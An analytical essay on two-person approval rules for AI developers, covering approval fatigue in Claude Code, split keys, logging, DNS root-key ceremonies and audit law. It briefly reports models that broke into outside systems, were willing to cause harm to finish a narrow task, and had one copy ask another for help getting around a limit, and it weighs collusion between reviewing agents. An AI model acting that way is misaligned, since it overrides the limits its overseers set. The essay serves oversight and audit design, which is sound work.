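When a person supervises an agent directly, the agent does the work and the person is the second party. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked its user's permission before changing a file or running a command. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93 per cent of these requests and paid less attention to each one as they saw more.

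The 93 per cent doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests were probably harmless. To measure attention, a test has to include a request that the user ought to refuse. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes such a test, commissioned by Anthropic. The testing company recruited 1,053 paid developers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent, about 143 people, refused it.

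Claude Code also has an automatic mode, in which software decides whether to approve requests. Anthropic reported that this mode would have blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, and has made it the default for most customers. Willison accepts that it is better than constantly asking people for approval, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Anthropic was comparing its own product with the human reviewers whose work it was meant to reduce. The paid testers also probably had less at stake than an engineer guarding an employer's most valuable model.

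Even so, a tired approver seems to add little. The automatic mode misses 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. If a person who misses 86.4 per cent reviewed whatever got through, and the two made errors independently, together they would miss 9.5 per cent (0.11 × 0.864). All those interruptions would lower the miss rate by only 1.5 percentage points. A developer would do better to let software handle routine requests and have people review only the few that matter, such as access to weights, where an approver might see two requests a week instead of 200 a day.

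### Whether two copies of one model count as two people

If agents can approve each other's work, a developer has to decide whether one agent writing a change and another reviewing it satisfies a rule that requires two people. Clinton argues that separate agents are a real check on each other because each has its own identity, permissions and context (the text it has been given to work from). A reviewing agent that starts with a fresh context has not seen the reasoning that misled the first agent, so its check can be more independent than that of a nurse whose colleague has just told her the dose. If an attacker misleads one agent with hidden instructions, another that never read them may catch the result. Agents also don't have to leave a patient to do a check, as nurses may, and every approval can leave a record.

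Clinton goes further and writes that agents with separate, narrow tasks "do not share biases and blindspots". He gives no measurements to support this, and it is hard to believe if the agents run on the same model, because they have had the same training. A second copy may well catch a mistake caused by a distracting remark in the first one's context, but both will probably make a mistake that comes from training. The three approvers at Citibank shared a misunderstanding even though they had separate accounts.

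Shared tendencies matter as much as shared errors. Anthropic's preliminary explanation for the July incidents includes two such tendencies. The models interpreted evidence in a way that let them keep believing the internet was simulated, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. A reviewer with the same tendencies might find the first agent's reasons persuasive. One copy may also ask another for help getting around a limit, as the incident response agent showed.

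A developer can partly test by experiment whether a second copy of an AI agent adds an independent check. Anthropic already tries out new AI reviewers by inserting malicious changes, and it could use the same method to count the faults that two reviewers both miss. Suppose one agent misses 100 of 1,000 planted faults. If a second copy were equally good and fully independent, about ten faults would get past both. If 80 get past both, the second copy has caught only a fifth of what the first missed. A human reviewer who misses 300 of the 1,000 faults when working alone, but catches half of the 100 that the agent missed, would leave only 50. The human would then be the better second reviewer, despite being less accurate alone, because their mistakes overlap less with the agent's.

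Planting faults is a poor way to test whether two agents would collude, because testers can only plant faults they have thought of. That uncertainty is tolerable for an ordinary code change, which engineers can reverse. But it is a strong reason to require a human approver for copying weights or giving a model without safeguards internet access, and to choose someone who did not instruct the requesting agent.

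## How compliance in AI operations could be checked

A developer that wants a second person to approve copies of model weights can set a policy for staff to follow, or it can build the storage system so that no copy starts until two people have presented separate credentials. Like nurses' double checks and missile crews' door rules, a policy depends on people choosing to comply, so somebody has to check how often they do. If the system enforces the rule, nobody can leave out the second person through haste or forgetfulness.

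An auditor of an enforced rule therefore checks instead whether there is another way to reach the weights, who can change the system's settings, and whether the two credentials always belong to two different people. Enforcement also does not make the second person pay attention, and it can make people hurry, as the locked computers did in the Michigan children's unit.

### Tools for enforcing the rule and recording departures

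A developer can encrypt its stored weights and divide the key among n people so that any m of them, but no fewer, can unlock the weights together. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose the key is 42 and any two holders should be enough. Whoever sets up the scheme draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 42, picks its slope at random, and gives each holder one point on the line. Two points determine the line and so reveal the 42, but a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. If three holders are needed, a parabola replaces the line, and in general the curve is a polynomial of degree m − 1. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, so that m − 1 shares reveal nothing about the key.

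The choice of m and n trades convenience against safety. The table assumes that each holder can be reached 70 per cent of the time, that one holder in 1,000 would misuse the key, and that holders are independent of each other.

| Scheme | Chance of reaching enough holders | Chance that enough holders would misuse the key |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 49% | 1 in 1 million |
| 2 of 5 | 97% | 1 in 100,000 |
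| 3 of 7 | 97% | about 1 in 29 million |

Three of seven looks best, but the last column is too optimistic because one dishonest key holder may recruit another. Split keys protect only stored copies of a model. The servers that answer customers also hold a decrypted copy, because the model can't run without one.

For code, the most detailed public standard is SLSA's *Source*, part of an industry specification for proving how software was made. At the highest of its four levels, the system that stores the code must require two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch, such as the version the company releases. They must approve the change in its final form, so an edit after approval needs another review. Reviewers must also see clearly what the change will do.

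When each change is made, the system has to record who made it and which controls were in force. If an administrator switches off two-party review and somebody changes the code before it is back on, the organisation loses its claim to continuous enforcement and must start again from a later change. Anyone allowed to read the code may also read these records, so an AI developer could show both to an auditor without making either public.

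SLSA defines a trusted person as a human. If an AI agent writes a change and one engineer approves it, only one trusted person has agreed, so the change needs a second human reviewer. But an organisation may permanently exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates outside packages, if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent would probably not meet the spirit of this condition, because an engineer can change what it does just by giving it different instructions. A developer that granted the exception anyway might claim SLSA's highest level for code that fewer than two people had read.

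Auditors also need logs that nobody can rewrite unnoticed. A common method gives each entry a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the entry and the previous entry's hash. If somebody alters entry 500, its hash and every later one change. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside. The hash reveals nothing about the log's contents, but the recipient can later confirm that the log still produces it. The method can't detect an access that was never logged or an entry that was false when it was written.

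In an emergency, the system can give one person access immediately, alert someone else, end the access after a few hours and open a review that the person given access cannot close. An auditor can then count overdue reviews, which is easier than judging whether each emergency was genuine.

### The ceremonies for the internet's root key

The most public two-person rule protects the root key of the Domain Name System, which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Computers can check that a translation is genuine by following a chain of digital signatures up to this key. IANA, which manages the root, normally holds a ceremony every three months to sign the working keys for a later quarter.

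CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that the private part of the root key stays inside tamper-resistant devices, in locked safes inside locked rooms. The credentials for using the devices are in deposit boxes. Under IANA's *KSK Key Management Procedure* (2024), opening a box requires both the ceremony administrator's guard key and the key of a crypto officer, a trusted outsider from the internet's technical community. The administrator may enter the outer areas alone but must have a witness in the ceremony room and the safe room. According to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, the witness also checks that the administrator follows a written script, and records every deviation.

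IANA then publishes the evidence. For the ceremony of 12 August 2026 in El Segundo, California, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the proposed script, the annotated script, footage from three audit cameras and the machines' logs. Anyone can compare what the staff planned with what they did. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) lists an annotated script and footage even for routine maintenance on a safe in April 2026.

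Exceptions are common in DNS root key signing ceremonies. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremony scheduling* lists the usual causes as errors in the script, missteps, missing staff, and faulty hardware or software. The people in the room agree on a plan, carry it out and document the exception. In *DNS Root Key Signing*, on the blog of LACNIC, Latin America's internet address registry, a crypto officer said one ceremony was the first without an exception in two years in the role. If a rehearsed procedure with a witness and cameras regularly departs from its script, a developer that reports no exceptions in hundreds of accesses to model weights probably isn't recording them.

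The rule has also stopped IANA from using its own key. In February 2020, staff were replacing the locks on two safes when the second lock failed and its safe would not open, according to APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020). The safe had to be drilled open, and the ceremony was postponed. At least three crypto officers must attend a ceremony, and they had travelled from around the world for a two-day slot. Kim Davies of IANA said outside representatives had watched the maintenance, in reply to readers who asked who had been there in the comments on Schneier's *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (2020).

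IANA's *KSK Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) describes an emergency signing process for when too few officers can attend. Staff film the signing and write statements about what happened. Once enough officers can travel, they hold an extraordinary ceremony and sign new material. Similarly, an AI developer that copied model weights in an emergency could later delete the copy and make a new one with two people present.

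An AI developer could not copy the whole arrangement. A ceremony takes an afternoon, happens about four times a year, and involves little secret information apart from the key itself. A developer's staff may need the weights every day, and footage of their screens would expose unreleased work. Publishing footage also doesn't ensure that outsiders check it, and few people are likely to sit through hours of recordings from three cameras.

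### An audit of access to model weights

An auditor could compare plans with events in private. In an example with invented numbers, a developer's storage system records 400 times that somebody opened or copied model weights over a year. The auditor matches these with the approvals, as in the server-room example, and finds that 380 have an approval and 8 appear in the emergency log. The other 12, or 3 per cent, are unexplained.

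Since the auditor examined every storage record, the 3 per cent has no sampling error for that year, but 12 in 400 is consistent with an underlying rate of anywhere from about 1.6 to 5.2 per cent. It is also very unlikely that all 12 were thefts. Nine might come from an automatic backup whose approval nobody had renewed, and two from a clock error, leaving one access for investigators. The seriousness of that access would depend greatly on whether the person read a single file or copied the whole model. The auditor should report both the original 12 and the number that remained unexplained afterwards, because the developer has an interest in accepting weak explanations.

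The 380 approvals need checking too. If 20 of them came after the access had begun, only 360 accesses, or 90 per cent, followed the rule. Some people may have copied more than they had asked for, or approved their own requests. For each of the eight emergencies, the auditor can check whether a matching system failure occurred at that time.

None of this covers weights outside the storage system. Before counting anything, the auditor needs a list of every place that holds a copy of the weights, including backups and the servers that run the model. If the system covers five of six locations, the 3 per cent figure does not cover the sixth.

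To test whether approvers think before they agree, the auditor mixes 30 faulty requests with the real ones over the year. One cites a project that ended months ago, and another asks for the whole model when a small part would do. Approving a planted request opens only a dummy file. The approvers refuse 24 of the 30, or 80 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 61 to 92 per cent).

This is far better than the paid developers did in the test that Willison described, but the auditor still can't tell whether the approvers catch two-thirds of such faults or nine-tenths. Estimating the rate to within about five percentage points would take roughly 250 planted requests, so approvers would spend much of their time reviewing fakes. Pooling several years of results would reduce the number needed each year.

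An approver who refused every request would score 100 per cent, so the auditor also has to count refusals of legitimate requests. If one approver was responsible for all six failures, that person needs training or a different job. If six approvers were responsible for one each, the request form may be obscuring information they need, as Citibank's screen did.

| Result | What it shows | What it misses |
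|---|---|---|
| 380 of 400 accesses have an approval (95%) | Most accesses went through the approval system | Late or careless approvals, and copies stored elsewhere |
| 8 of 400 are logged emergencies (2%) | Staff used the emergency route and recorded it | Whether they needed it |
| 12 of 400 are unexplained (3%) | Which accesses to investigate first | Accesses that left no storage record |
| 24 of 30 faulty requests refused (80%) | Approvers often notice faults of the planted kinds | Faults the tester did not think of, and collusion |

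### Who would do the checking

Internal auditors could start immediately because they already have access to the storage and approval records. But they report to the company whose staff they are checking. The NSA's inspector general is more independent than a corporate audit department, yet the office's finding on two-person access recurred for years.

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, OpenAI gives them access to unreleased models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and the staff responsible. Their assignments concern the models. Apollo, for example, will examine whether models might secretly work against their developers' intentions,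 and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. None of the assignments ITPro describes includes checking whether employees got approval for what they did. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so it could reasonably ask who approved starting it.

Illinois has the strongest audit law. Most recent rules, including those in California and New York and parts of the European Union's AI Act, mainly require developers to assess and disclose their own risks, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, also requires an annual independent audit from 1 January 2028. The audit requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose corporate group had revenue above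 $500 million in the previous year.

The act's sections on safety frameworks, audits and incident reports do not mention two-person rules, but they could still apply to them indirectly. Each developer must publish and follow a framework, which must include how it protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". A developer that promises two-person approval for every access to weights would have to keep that promise, and the auditor would have to report material deviations. If the framework lists multi-party approval only as an example, as OpenAI's current one does, the auditor has much less to test. The act may therefore encourage developers to write vague promises.

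The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, regardless of what the developer's framework commits it to, and may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. That access is enough to compare storage records with approvals. Planted requests would need the developer's cooperation, since the act does not give auditors an explicit right to test staff. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

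The act's duty to report incidents is narrower, because unauthorised access to weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The 12 unexplained accesses in the example would not qualify on that ground, even if one was a theft, so the state might learn of them only through the annual audit.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing in September 2026, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 sets out how outside verification organisations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The state agency could investigate registered auditors, remove them and refer them to the attorney general, according to the digest of AB 1405 published by CalMatters. The registry does not itself require anyone to undergo an audit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, an analysis of the bill's 2025 version, described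 it as preparation for audits that later laws might require. The registry could improve the quality of auditors who check two-person rules, but it does not create such a rule.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. The controls concern what models can do and whether they break into other systems. The text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), does not mention two-person rules or what one employee may do alone.

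The accord does not set up a common auditor or prescribe a test method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as corporate self-policing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the question of who audits the auditors. Her firm sells AI assessments, so stricter standards for assessors might bring it business, but the question is fair. A company that chooses and pays its auditor and agrees on the scope can leave two-person rules out of the audit without breaking any promise.

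The companies met officials again on 3 December. They agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Those standards are the earliest opportunity to introduce a two-person rule for weights, but nothing announced by then suggested that they would include one.

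The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity, but it does not mention two-person rules. The European Commission can demand documents and information to check compliance, evaluate models directly or through independent experts, and impose fines. It could probably demand records of who approved access to model weights, but it's unclear whether it will.

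### Three ways to use a second person

**Enforcing the rule everywhere by machine.** With this approach, nobody has to guess in advance which acts are dangerous. An edit to a configuration file may look trivial but switch off an alarm. When the system always requires a second credential, a dishonest insider cannot wait for a lapse, and honest staff avoid the awkwardness of asking a senior colleague to follow the rule. The system also produces the evidence an auditor needs as people do their work.

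Reviewing requests properly takes a lot of attention. Suppose 500 engineers each make ten requests a day, and an approver needs two minutes for each. Approvals then take about 167 hours a day, the full-time work of about 21 people. A company will be tempted to have approvers spend ten seconds per request instead, which would produce a perfect record but only nominal compliance. It will also have to give more people the power to approve, and the administrators who maintain the system will have more power than anyone it controls.

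A developer could keep the two-person rule for a few irreversible acts, so that its limited attention goes to mistakes that cannot be repaired, and make the second check independent. An approver would read the size and destination of a transfer from the storage system rather than from the requester's description. BTW Media's *DNSSEC Key Rollover and the Governance of Irreversible Mistakes*, which discusses changes of the internet's root key, argues that generating, publishing, activating and destroying a key are separate decisions, with different evidence and different chances of reversal, and that one approval cannot cover them all. By the same reasoning, a developer moving model weights to a new data centre would separately approve copying the weights, opening the new site to staff and deleting the old copy.

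Whoever draws up the list of irreversible acts may get it wrong. Independent checks are also hard to achieve, as the British transfusion audit showed. The rarer the act, the longer it takes to collect enough planted requests to judge how well the approvers perform.

An AI developer could make one competent, named engineer responsible for an act and use software to detect problems quickly, much as Westbrook would trust individual nurses. The engineer would not have to wait for a second person's approval. A program that flags unusual transfers also works differently from a human approver, so it may be less likely to make the same mistake as the engineer.

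This works only if detection is faster than the harm. Two terabytes of weights take about 27 minutes to copy over a connection of ten gigabits per second, so an alarm read the next morning would come too late. The limit on copying therefore matters as much as the alarm. With the 20-gigabyte daily limit from the earlier example, a thief would have only 1 per cent of the weights after a day, and the same alarm would come in plenty of time. Detection can also be far slower than its designers expect, as it was when Anthropic's models broke into outside systems.

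A rough calculation helps to show when to use a second approver and when to use automatic detection. Suppose an approval takes ten minutes of somebody's time, worth $25, and the second person catches half of all bad requests. If the theft of a model's weights would cost $1 billion, approving each request for access to them is worth the cost even if only one request in 20 million is bad. For an ordinary code change with a one in 100 chance of causing $1,000 of damage, the second person prevents an average of $5 of damage for $25 of effort, so automatic detection is better unless it also costs more than $5 per change. These probabilities are guesses. The conclusion about weights would hold even if they were far off, but the conclusion about code depends on how often a small change disables something important, which a developer could find out from its own records.

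An experiment would give better evidence. A developer could randomly assign teams to either compulsory second approval or single approval with automatic detection, plant harmless faults in both groups, and compare how many faults go undetected, how long the others last before they are caught, and how long staff wait. The experiment would need about 200 planted faults in each group to distinguish reliably between catch rates of 80 and 90 per cent. Reaching that number would be feasible within months for code but would take years for access to weights, even with dummy files, and several developers might have to pool their results. Developers' records of exceptions would also help. If the use of emergency exceptions rises wherever second approval is compulsory, the rule is too slow for the work.

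### Secrecy and speed

Developers can object that approval records would reveal unreleased projects and the names of people whom spies might approach. Illinois allows a developer to make auditors read documents on its premises and to restrict their note-taking. The developer may then redact the published report, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy permits. If the developer also regularly sent the auditor hashes of the approval log, the auditor would have some assurance that nobody had altered it before the visit.

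A developer could publish annual counts, such as 400 accesses, 12 initially unexplained and one still unexplained, without revealing anything about a project. Approvers' test scores are more sensitive, since a low score might encourage a thief. The developer could give the auditor the exact score and publish only whether it was above a minimum set beforehand. If it published nothing, outsiders would know as little about its compliance as they do about compliance in the NSA's server rooms.

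The objection that two-person approval is slow is weak for model weights. At ten minutes each, 400 approvals a year take about 67 hours. Requesters could wait longer than ten minutes, particularly at night, but a developer can pay someone to be on call. The objection is much stronger for code, because AI agents now write it faster than any affordable number of human approvers could read it carefully.
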